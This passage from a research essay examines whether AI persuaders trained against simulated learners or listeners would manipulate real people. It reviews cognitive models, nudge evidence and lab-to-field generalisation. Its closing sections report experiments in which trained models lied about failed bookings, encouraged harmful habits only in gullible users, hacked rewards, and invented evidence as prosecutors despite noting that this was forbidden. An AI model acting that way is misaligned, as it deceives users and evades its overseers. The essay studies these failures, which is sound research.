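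For a persuader, the tests on unfamiliar tasks matter more. One test changed only the story of a well-known decision task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur assigned a probability of about 60% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for a cognitive model fitted to the spaceship version. Another test used a bandit task with three options. A cognitive model fitted to a two-option task assigned only 38% to people's choices, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while Centaur assigned 66%. This suggests that the older kind of model transfers poorly, since adding one option made it nearly useless.

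Centaur had not been trained on the three-option task, but its training data included similar ones, bandits with two options and with more than three. It also predicted people's responses better than the original Llama (a loss of 1.65 against 1.92) in a study of logical reasoning, a domain the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, but they had no cognitive model to compare it with. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six further kinds of task, including moral decisions and economic games. They acknowledge that Psych-101 is largely about learning and decision-making, that its participants come mostly from Western, educated and rich populations, and that it leaves out anything hard to put into words.

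### Predicting a move and playing the game

Centaur's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching human behaviour shows that a model thinks like a human. An adversary does not need its learner model to think like a person, so these objections matter far less here than failures of prediction do.

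Researchers at Zhejiang University suspect that Centaur makes too little use of its instructions. In tests described in The Brighter Side's *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they removed the instructions and concluded that the model had probably overfitted, learning patterns in the answers rather than what each task required. If so, it would probably perform poorly in a new task, where the instructions carry much of the information about what has changed. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's.

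The most relevant criticism is about how researchers test such models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole sequence of choices. Imagine a player who picks the left square for 50 turns, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and picks the right square for the next 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be wrong about once in 100 turns, but if the same model has to generate all the choices itself, it will keep picking the left square forever.

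An adversary trains against a learner model that generates its own choices, with no real person's choices to correct it. Good scores on predicting a person's next choice therefore don't establish that a model is suitable for training an adversary.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play a bandit task in which the better option changes halfway, it adapted only weakly. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama predicted single choices less well but switched more convincingly. The benchmark in this task was a standard learning model, not people. They also tested Centaur on the horizon task, a bandit task in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not reproduce that difference, although the task was in its training data. On a card-sorting test outside that data, it stuck to outdated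 rules and lost track of correct ones far more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also run the horizon task and reported success. Their simulated players earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Both reports can be right, because two groups can earn the same total while differing in how their choices change from turn to turn. The turn-by-turn pattern is what matters for training an adversary, because the adversary controls only the timing of rewards.

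### A success under easier conditions

The best evidence in Centaur's favour since then comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes contributors to both the model and the critique. The study tested whether theories developed on Centaur alone would hold for people. The task was a choice between two products, each with up to five ratings of differing reliability. Language models designed experiments, Centaur supplied the answers, and the weaker of two competing theories was rewritten in each of 25 rounds.

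The better of the two final theories was then tested on ten experiments with people. Its predictions of the share of people choosing a given product had a root-mean-square error of about 14 percentage points. The error was about 33 points for a classic rule, under which people choose based on the most reliable rating that differs between the products. It was about 13 points for theories that the same system had developed from human answers, but these had an advantage because they were derived from those ten experiments.

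So something learned from a simulator did carry over to people. But Jagadish and colleagues attribute the success partly to task conditions that an adversary would not have. Participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur's trouble with sequences did not matter. The task also closely resembled one in the training data. And their system needed Centaur only to tell competing theories apart, while the language models kept the search to plausible theories. An adversary would search for whatever changes the simulator's choices most, whether or not it is plausible. The researchers advise switching to human participants once experiments move away from the simulator's training data.

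### Simulated audiences for persuasion

Persuasion takes place in words, so a model of how people learn to choose between two squares can't be used to train a persuader. Researchers usually use a simulated participant instead, which is a model that answers in place of a human subject. Most often, this is a language model told to play someone who holds a given opinion.

One test of such a model is whether it can predict how far a real conversation changed someone's mind. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcripts of their 1,035 conversations and each person's initial rating of a belief from 0 to 100, then asked for the final rating. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done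 almost as well. Adding people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

The models had an easier task than a simulator would, because the transcripts included the person's own replies. GPT-4o underestimated the changes by 1.3 points on average without the personal details, and Llama 3.1 overestimated them by 2.8. All four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. A persuader could also use a simulator to pick the best message even if it mispredicts individuals, as long as it gets the average effect of each message right.

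Another difficulty is that language models may be too rational. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, turned criminal trials from London's Old Bailey into games in which a prosecutor reveals evidence to a court. Large models playing the court came fairly close to Bayes' rule by default, whereas people depart from it in systematic ways. The researchers therefore instructed or trained models to follow equations from behavioural economics, such as

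P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)^β × P(guilty)^α.

When both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely and the evidence is four times as probable under guilt as under innocence, the court should put the probability of guilt at 80%. If β is 0.5 instead, the court under-reacts, treating the evidence as only twice as probable under guilt, and arrives at 67%.

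Small persuaders trained against a mixture of such courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian courts. Cheng and colleagues found an advantage even when the audience was GPT-5-mini, so varied training seems to help with an unfamiliar listener. But GPT-5-mini is another language model, and it and the simulated courts may share quirks that people do not have.

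### What a faulty listener teaches

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared simulated listeners with people message by message. In the conversations with people, GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial view, and participants rated their belief after every message. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

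The team built three simulated listeners. The first was a language model playing a person. The second was the same, but with a description of related beliefs added to its instructions. The third represented beliefs with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that each argument raises or lowers according to rules, and used a language model only to interpret arguments and write replies.

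The researchers then tried a persuader that made no argument and just repeated that the proposition was true, or that it was false. Both of the ordinary language-model listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5. One listener began with about 3% belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%, while repetition raised it to 92%. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the repeater came second with one of these listeners and first with the other, ahead of every frontier model. It came last with the Bayesian network.

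A company training a persuader against either ordinary listener would reward it for every shift in the listener's belief. Early in training, some replies would happen to assert more and argue less, and those would score well. Training would make such replies more common until the persuader did little but repeat itself, which would score very well in simulation but confuse real customers. The two-square adversary had the same problem, but a simulator can be wrong in far more ways when the task involves language.

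Moore and colleagues did not try the repeater on people, so they can't say how large the fault is, though few people would go from 3% to 92% on hearing a claim restated. More worryingly, the fault did not show up in a test on ordinary conversations. The researchers replayed conversations with 76 people about a single proposition and compared each listener's final beliefs with those of a person who had started from similar ones. The two listeners swayed by repetition and the one that wasn't all had errors between 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly smaller than the error from using another person as the prediction (0.151).

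The Bayesian network is the most promising of the three, but it is still unproven. A language model acting as judge rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 out of 100 against 80), but that score depends as much on the judge as on the network. The researchers also had to build a separate network for each proposition.

### How accurate would a general model have to be?

A convincing test would use a new task, unlike any in the model's training data, where people get feedback and respond to one another over many turns. Researchers would finalize the model before collecting any data on that task. They would have it play whole games or conversations by itself, then compare its choices with people's as an adversary steers them, because a model can be accurate in ordinary play and still make errors that an adversary exploits.

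Results from the two-square game suggest a rough standard. When the learner model was fitted to players of that game, the adversary kept about three quarters of its simulated effect with real people. An adversary built for the wrong kind of player achieved between a fifth and a third of what the right one did. If an adversary using a general model, with no data from a new task, kept three quarters of a sizeable simulated effect with people there, the general model would be working about as well as a purpose-built one, and designers would not need to collect their own data for tasks of that kind. If the adversary kept only about a quarter, they would still need to collect it.

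For conversation, a simulator's errors in predicting individual changes of belief would have to fall well below 22 points, the error from predicting the average change for everyone. It would be even more important that the simulator rank persuaders in the same order as people do, including the bare repeater and the persuader trained on that simulator. A simulator that got this order right could still be useful for training even if it missed the size of every effect, because training consists largely of comparing attempts and keeping the better one. Moore and colleagues leave for future work whether trained persuaders transfer to people.

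## Do the weaknesses exploited in games affect real decisions?

Even an accurate learner model helps a persuader only if the tendencies it describes also affect decisions outside the game. Players of the two-square game returned to a square that had rewarded them and neglected one that seemed unrewarding. Whether people choose a pension or a loan in the same way depends partly on how they learn and partly on how the decision is set up.

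### A hundred clicks and one pension

Suppose an employee is choosing between two pension funds on a provider's website, and the provider earns more from one of them. The provider is in the adversary's position, but the choice differs from the games in most other ways.

| Feature | Two-square game | Pension choice | Likely effect on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of feedback | The adversary sets every payoff | Markets set the returns, and the provider decides how to present them | Weaker |
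| Frequency of feedback | After each of 100 choices | A yearly statement, with the final result decades away | Weaker for steering by rewards, stronger for false claims |
| Stakes | One cent a turn | Possibly years of income | Probably weaker |
| Leaving | The game goes on only if the player picks a square | The employee can delay, do nothing or sometimes move the money | Weaker, unless doing nothing suits the provider |
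| Other people | The player is alone with a screen | Colleagues, advisers and newspapers have opinions | Weaker |
| Suspicion | The player has little reason for it | The employee knows that the provider is selling something | Weaker |
| Language | Instructions only | Brochures, calls and chats | Stronger |

The frequency of feedback probably matters most. The adversary used a player's early choices to decide how to treat the later ones. An employee who chooses a fund once gives the provider no such sequence, so the provider cannot offer a run of early rewards or hide a reward behind the other option. But slow feedback also makes a lie harder to detect. A player who is falsely told that the left square always gives a reward will find out within a few clicks, while someone who believes a false claim about a fund's long-term returns may not discover the mistake until retirement.

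Higher stakes give the employee a reason to compare charges and ask questions, but they also give the provider a reason to spend more on persuasion. They don't make an unfamiliar choice any easier. Someone who can't understand the charges may think hard and still take whichever fund the website lists first. The freedom to walk away also offers little protection if people who do nothing are put in the fund the provider prefers.

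Language lets the provider do things the adversary could not, such as creating expectations about outcomes the employee has never experienced or playing on the fear of being poor in old age. However, a colleague or a regulator can check a written claim, unlike a sequence of payoffs, which contains no claim.

The game also required the adversary to assign as many rewards to the other square as to the target, a handicap few sellers face. A provider, for example, can put every advantage it controls on one fund. Some real persuaders do have a fixed budget, though. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of a seminar organiser who knows which guest lecturers are interesting and has to spread them over the year to keep students coming.

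### Where everyday life looks like the game

Some settings are much more like the game than the pension decision. On a social media feed, the company picks an item, sees within seconds whether the user stops to look, and then picks the next one. It may do this hundreds of times in an evening. The user is usually alone, and so little is at stake in each choice that there is little reason to stop and think about it.

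A gambling machine also gives instant feedback on a long series of small choices, and its rewards are irregular, like the adversary's. But regulators in many places require random results, so the machine can't time wins to suit a particular player. Apps that hand out points, badges or coupons face no such restriction, so their designers can offer a reward just as a user's interest starts to fade, much as the adversary did when a player strayed from the target.

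In all these settings users can stop at any time, so the company has a strong interest in keeping them there. The behaviour it targets may simply be continued use.

### Likes and the next post

If people learn from rewards on social media as they do in games, the number of likes they receive should affect how soon they post again. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, using just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on discussion sites about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

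The researchers borrowed a theory about rats that can press a lever for food whenever they like. Pressing quickly takes effort, while waiting delays the next reward, and this delay costs more when rewards are plentiful. The simplest cost with both properties is

cost = C/τ + R̄τ,

where τ is the wait between actions, C is how much the effort bothers the animal, and R̄ is the average reward it has come to expect per unit of time. The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R̄), so an animal that expects four times the reward should wait half as long. For a person on Instagram, the action is a post and the reward is the likes.

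For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model in which people learn R̄ from their likes and adjust how long they wait between posts fit better than one in which they post at a fixed average rate. When a user's estimated R̄ was high for them, the gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter than when it was low. On the other three sites, the gaps were 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. One group of users barely responded to likes at all, and people with many Instagram followers seemed to get less out of each like.

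These records can't rule out other explanations. Someone on holiday may take better photographs, collect more likes and post more often, even if the likes don't affect how often they post. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them, giving each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes (P = 0.013).

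In that experiment, the researchers secretly changed the rewards, as the adversary does, in a setting much like a social media feed, and people's behaviour shifted. But they didn't adapt the likes to each person, and they changed how often people posted rather than what they believed or bought.

More recent work suggests that likes explain only part of why people post. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting ones combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response. They fitted better than the model Lindström and colleagues used. The team finalized the analysis on one part of the sample and then repeated it on 1,558 other users, where a combined model again fitted best. People tended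 to post sooner after a post that had received more likes than usual, as reward learning predicts, even though the median user averaged only about one like per post.

The most frequent posters relied more on habit, so someone rationing likes would probably influence them less than occasional posters. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface may affect habitual users more than changing the rewards. Their model is a simplification. For example, it treats all posts as the same kind of action and assumes that the number of likes does not depend on how often someone posts.

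### Choosing a takeaway

Ordering dinner online resembles a bandit task with far more than two options, since customers learn how good a restaurant is mainly by trying it. Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, studied about 1.6 million orders by 195,333 customers of a delivery service. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, which appears to use the same data, identifies the service as Deliveroo and reports 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities over February and March 2018.

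The customers explored in ways that models of laboratory tasks predict. They were drawn to restaurants they were uncertain about, and they adjusted how much they explored based on the average quality of restaurants in their city. They also used the features of restaurants they knew to judge ones they had never tried.

This is good evidence that people learn from experience when they spend their own money on real purchases. But Schulz and colleagues studied how customers learn, not whether someone could steer them, and their findings could help or hinder an adversary. The adversary in the two-square game hid rewards on the other square and relied on players not looking there. That tactic would work less well on customers who are curious about unfamiliar options, because they will look. But customers also generalise, which would give a delivery company a kind of influence that wasn't possible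 in the two-square game. If one disappointing bowl of noodles puts a customer off every noodle shop in town, a company that chooses which restaurants to display can influence many later choices through a single order.

### Are the same people generous inside and outside the laboratory?

A process that most people share can carry over from games to real life even if the differences between people do not. Economists have studied these differences most closely in games about money and fairness, such as the trust game. The trust game is a single round of the investment game that Dezfouli and colleagues used to test MAX and FAIR.

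In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had 363 people come to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the second day, the participants played seven games in which they could share money, reject unfair offers, trust a stranger or contribute to a common fund. On the third day, they did an unrelated task and then received £30 in notes and coins for all three sessions. As they left, a research assistant asked them to help with some boxes, lend their phone, or donate to one of two charities or to the laboratory.

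Most people carried the boxes (88%) and lent their phone (70%), while the share who gave money ranged from 33% to 58%. But how people had played the games barely predicted who would help. Of 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. People had been fairly consistent from one game to the next, so the games did measure something about them.

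Each participant faced only one of the five situations, which left 44 to 73 people in each. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed weak relationships. The published version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier work. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field in those studies were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means behaviour in the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it.

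Wang and Navarro-Martinez then asked what would make a game more predictive. They started with the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of €5 to give another participant, and changed it step by step until it resembled a real request for a donation. A few days later, a woman with a collection bucket asked the players to give to a charity as they crossed a university square with €15 they had just received.

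| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Sharing €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Sharing it with a charity instead | about 0.18 |
| Sharing money earned by doing a dull task | about 0.58 |
| Handing that money to a person with a bucket | 0.65 |

The largest jump came when people had to give away money they had earned. When the experimenters had given them the money, even people who would later give nothing in the square donated €1.96 on average. Players of the two-square game also started with no money of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than they would be with a salary.

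None of these changes made the game better at predicting who would click links about volunteering in an email sent a few weeks later. The researchers had made the game more like one situation, and its results carried over only to that situation.

These correlations don't show whether a persuader's trick will work outside the laboratory. Suppose a false "last one in stock" notice makes every player of a shopping game and every customer of a real shop 10% more likely to buy. The trick would work in both places, but susceptibility in the game wouldn't correlate with susceptibility in the shop, because everyone is equally susceptible. The weak correlations are therefore a stronger argument against using a game to identify vulnerable people, as George and colleagues hope to do, than against using it to find a trick that works on most people.

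### How far do nudges move people?

Research on nudges measures average effects directly. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for instance by rewording a letter or preselecting an option, without forbidding anything or changing the price by much. Most nudges are meant to help, but like the adversaries, they rely on people responding to how a choice is arranged.

Researchers often express these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined many nudge studies and found an average d of 0.43. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which inflates such averages. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14, as Shani-Narkiss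 and colleagues report. If half of people would choose an option without a nudge, a d of 0.04 raises that share to about 52%.

In a companion letter, Szaszi and colleagues objected to relying on any single average, because nudges and settings differ so much that some nudges may work well while many do nothing. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to persuaders, who can't count on the average effect and would have to find out which nudges work in each new setting.

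DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the publication problem by obtaining all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, covering 23 million people. The average nudge in academic journals raised the share of people who did what was wanted by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. The researchers attributed most of the gap to selective publication, which small samples had made worse, and much of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

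The government figure is also a check on the corrected meta-analysis. The increase of 1.4 points was about 8% of the starting level, so take-up rose from roughly 17% to just under 19%. That is an effect size (d) of about 0.04, the same as the figure from Maier and colleagues, although the two teams used different data and methods.

By comparison, the RaCaS rule for the two-square game had a d of 1.16. This overstates the difference from nudges, because averaging each player's 100 clicks smooths out much of the chance in any single click. For one choice, a shift from 50% to 70% corresponds to a d of about 0.4, which is still ten times the effect of the average nudge.

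The gap doesn't show that steering is ten times weaker outside the laboratory. A typical government nudge was a letter or email that most people saw once and that didn't respond to what they did, whereas RaCaS controlled all the feedback and responded to every click. The nudge figures are therefore a good guide to how a single message can affect a choice like the pension, but a poor guide to what an adaptive system could do in a feed. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may work less well in real settings, but they also call its effect a lower bound because they chose many design details arbitrarily and could have improved them. The effect may be a lower bound for the game, but their data don't establish one for real settings.

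### The argument between Levitt, List and Camerer

Economists have long debated how well laboratory findings apply outside the lab. Steven Levitt and John List opened the modern debate in 2007 by warning about experiments on generosity and fairness. According to Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, they listed six differences between experiments and real life that could mislead researchers. Experimenters watch the participants, who are rarely anonymous. The context affects behaviour in ways the experimenter can't fully control, and the stakes are unlike those of real life. Participants differ from the people who make the real decisions, and experiments artificially limit the available options and the time over which people act.

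Some of these differences matter less for the steering games. People may give more to a stranger when a professor is watching, but the players were anonymous workers at their own computers, and their choice of square didn't affect how kind they looked. The low stakes and limited options are more serious, because players couldn't decline both squares, look up the odds or come back the next day. The choice of participants could make steering look easier or harder than it would be in real decisions. People who do small online tasks for a living may click faster and think less than someone choosing a pension, but they have also seen many experiments and may be quicker to suspect one.

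In *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011), Colin Camerer replied that Levitt and List had judged experiments by a standard most were never meant to meet. An experiment meant to establish a general principle about how incentives, rules or information affect behaviour can do so without imitating any particular market. He also argued that when researchers had deliberately matched a laboratory task to a field setting, the laboratory and field results had mostly agreed.

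The later evidence partly supports both sides. The first study by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez supports the warning, since games stripped of context predicted almost nothing. The experiment with the collection bucket supports Camerer's point about matching, because the correlation tripled once the game resembled the street setting. But the game failed to predict interest in volunteering, which fits Levitt and List's view that context matters and suggests that a close match improves predictions only for the situation it copies.

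How closely an experiment must resemble real life depends on the claim. The two-square game is a sensible way to show that people neglect an option that seems to have stopped giving rewards, and its artificiality is an advantage because it removes other explanations. But predicting how many customers a shopping assistant could steer towards expensive headphones would require an experiment that resembles the shop.

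### Direction and size

Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund (2015) pointed out that much of this dispute concerns the size of effects, while most experimenters claim only to have found their direction. An effect's direction generalises if the same cause changes behaviour in the same way in a new setting, and its size generalises if the change is also equally large. If a warning label cut sales of a drink by 30% in a laboratory but by 2% in shops, the direction of the effect would have generalised but not its size.

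The evidence on rewards supports the first kind of generalisation much better than the second. People tended to post faster when they received more likes, both on all four sites that Lindström and colleagues studied and in their experiment. But the effect on Instagram was more than twice that on the men's fashion site. The researchers also analysed the experiment in the same way as the field data, using each person's estimated R̄ instead of the number of likes the experiment had assigned. The difference in waiting times was then about 28%, compared with 8% to 18% on the real sites. On this measure the laboratory effect was the largest of the five, although minutes in an experiment are hard to compare with days on Instagram.

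Nudges also had a positive effect on average in the government trials, but the effect was about a sixth of the size that journals had reported.

Dan and Loewenstein found something similar when they tested schedules designed for CATIE, the rival model of how people choose, on simulated Q-learners. The Q-learners picked the target 53% of the time under the fixed schedule and 52% under the reactive one, compared with 64% and 70% under schedules designed for Q-learners. The CATIE schedules still increased choices of the target slightly, but both did worse than the simple rule of putting the target's rewards first (55%). A persuader who isn't sure how people learn in a new setting may therefore do better with a simple method than with a carefully optimised one.

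Several things could change the size of an effect without reversing it. Eckstein and colleagues found that the same person's learning rate can differ greatly between tasks. Friends, prices and rival advertisements also influence people's decisions, and a persuader on a website may control only a small part of what people experience.

Negative feedback may not even change behavior in the expected direction. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which users whose posts were rated negatively went on to write worse ones, where learning theory would predict an improvement. An insult may teach someone to do better, or it may make them angry. Researchers can't distinguish between these responses with a game that pays in cents, because it leaves out most of what people feel when others judge them.

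The games are weak grounds for expecting a large effect on someone choosing a pension. But even the average effect from the government trials, 1.4 percentage points, would change 140,000 decisions if a company had ten million users, and a company with a feed could try again the next day. None of these field studies included an adversary that adapted to each user, so we still don't know how much that would add.

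## Does training a language model on simple tasks make it manipulate in complex ones?

The two-square adversary could only assign rewards to squares, but a language model uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to play games, reply to customers and give advice about pensions. Training the model to improve at one task may therefore also change what it does in others.

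What carries over could be skill at influence or a disposition to attempt manipulation, and researchers have to measure the two separately.

### How a reward changes what a model writes

Several recent experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score R. The method then compares each score with the others in the group:

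A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the words in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a model argues the same criminal case four times, and a simulated juror ends up 40%, 50%, 50% and 80% sure that the defendant is guilty. The mean is 55% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so the values of A are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. If the last attempt did best because it included an invented witness, training will make the model invent witnesses more often. The formula contains nothing about honesty, so developers who care about it have to include it in the score.

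### Users who reward bad advice

In an early demonstration, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Some users treated it as a therapist, and others asked for help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or an opinion on politics.

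The model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations before training. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use in users who wanted to hear that drug use was fine. When the booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see, the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination.

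In the therapy setting, the researchers then limited the harmful incentive to a minority of users, whose background notes contained signs that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their bad habits and gave everyone else sound advice.

These results don't show transfer to a new task, because the model faced the same kinds of conversation in training and testing. Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scores were often no worse than before training. The bad behaviour may have been confined to conversations like those in training, or the tests may have been poor at finding it. The result with the 2% of gullible users makes the second explanation plausible, since a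 model that misbehaves only with such users will score well on a test that includes none. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers concede that their feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. They argue that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority of users.

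### When does a bad habit spread?

Lying about a booking to get a thumbs-up is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model trained for long enough against a flawed evaluator may learn a general strategy of looking for such flaws and then use it in new tasks.

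*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides some evidence of spreading. It tested for misalignment, which includes manipulation and many other kinds of behaviour developers don't want. Misalignment rose clearly around the time a model began to hack its rewards, and there was no such rise in training runs where the model never discovered a hack. The comparison is useful, although the researchers did not choose at random which runs would discover one.

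A further experiment changed the training instructions to present hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Models trained this way scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. This makes some intuitive sense, since a child who learns to bluff at poker, where everyone expects it, won't necessarily start lying about homework.

The researchers also trained a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged in a debate, and described its own hacks more favourably. But the researchers concluded that this training did not stop misalignment from spreading, so believing that hacking is acceptable is apparently not enough to prevent it.

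If inoculation works the same way for manipulation, training a model on a game where lying is part of the rules may be less likely to make it dishonest than training it on a task where it lies against its instructions. Nobody has compared the two directly, but researchers have studied a task of the second kind.

### A prosecutor trained to get convictions

The most relevant experiment so far is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). It used the Old Bailey trials that Cheng and colleagues had turned into persuasion games. A small language model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor. It received a numbered list of the evidence and made three speeches to a juror, played by a larger model from the same family. The prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

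The reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and f is a score for writing in the required format. The researchers trained each prosecutor for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested it on 100 others.

One version of the juror started out 10% sure that the defendant was guilty. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised that belief by an average of 49 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86 points, to about 96%.

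The prosecutors did this partly by making up evidence. They invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. In a case about a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor, the trained model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the list, and all the trials in the collection took place in or before 1913, when surveillance video didn't exist.

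The juror's instructions made such inventions unusually effective. They told the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The juror couldn't see the list, so an invented fact counted for as much as a real one and could be far more damning. The juror who began at 10% was also told to demand decisive, corroborated proof, which the prosecutor could supply most easily by inventing it. Against this juror, the trained Qwen3-4B used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games against a juror who began at 50%.

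The model could also have won by honest means. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games for links between the prosecutor's tactics and the juror's final belief, controlling for differences between cases and prompts. False information, distorted evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly linked to a higher belief in guilt, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as appeals to logic. The reward didn't distinguish between legitimate and manipulative tactics, so training could favour whichever were easiest for the model.

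### From the courtroom to a house viewing

Wei and colleagues then tested the trained models in two settings that were not in their training. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using up to five facts, such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, using statements such as the true one that exercise helps or the false one that herbal tea does.

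After the courtroom training, the models made up substantially more claims in both settings, and Qwen3-8B made up more than twice as many as before. This meets the definition of transfer, because the two versions of each model differed only in that training. It suggests that rewarding a model for persuasion in one task can make it more deceptive in another.

Some of the increase could still be a side effect of reinforcement learning in general, which might make a small model less accurate whatever the reward. A second set of training runs partly tests this. In these runs, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic the prosecutor used, the same reduction as for losing 30 points of the juror's belief. After 200 steps, the models used about 55% fewer kinds of forbidden tactic per game than at the start, and they also used fewer in the house and nutrition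 settings. So courtroom training doesn't always make models worse in other settings, and the reward affects whether it does. However, the penalty worked better against pressure tactics than against distortions such as invented evidence, so a general loss of accuracy may explain part of the rise in false claims.

The prosecutors' effect on the juror also grew less with the penalty than without it, increasing by only about a quarter.

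Instructions alone did not stop the models from manipulating. When given a list of 11 forbidden tactics, Qwen3-4B used 6% fewer per game and Qwen3-8B used 14% fewer. Most of this reduction disappeared once training rewarded only the juror's belief. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it anyway in the speech that followed.

For the house and nutrition settings, the published results cover the models' tactics and false claims, but not whether buyers or patients became more likely to agree. These results are therefore evidence about how the models tend to behave, and the models may have become more dishonest without becoming more convincing.

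### Were the false claims lies?

A person who sincerely repeats a false rumour misleads others without trying to manipulate them. Wei and colleagues tested whether the models were similarly mistaken about the evidence they invented. They collected 100 made-up claims from each of three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true.

The claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But the models themselves got worse at recognising false claims as training went on. They also did worse when asked during a trial, while playing the prosecutor, than when asked outside it. So some of the invented evidence was probably a mistake rather than a lie.

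Mistakes do not seem to have been the main cause. When the researchers also trained the models to recognise false claims, the models became almost perfect at it but used nearly as many forbidden tactics per game as before. The models trained with a penalty used fewer forbidden tactics without becoming much better at recognising false claims. A model's ability to recognise false claims seems largely separate from its willingness to make them to a juror, and rewards had more effect on that willingness.

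### Practice at persuasion without lies

Other experiments have looked for skill. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender commits to a rule for revealing information, and a rational receiver who knows the rule updates her beliefs accordingly. She can't be misled on average. If μ₀ is her initial belief and μ is her belief after a message, then

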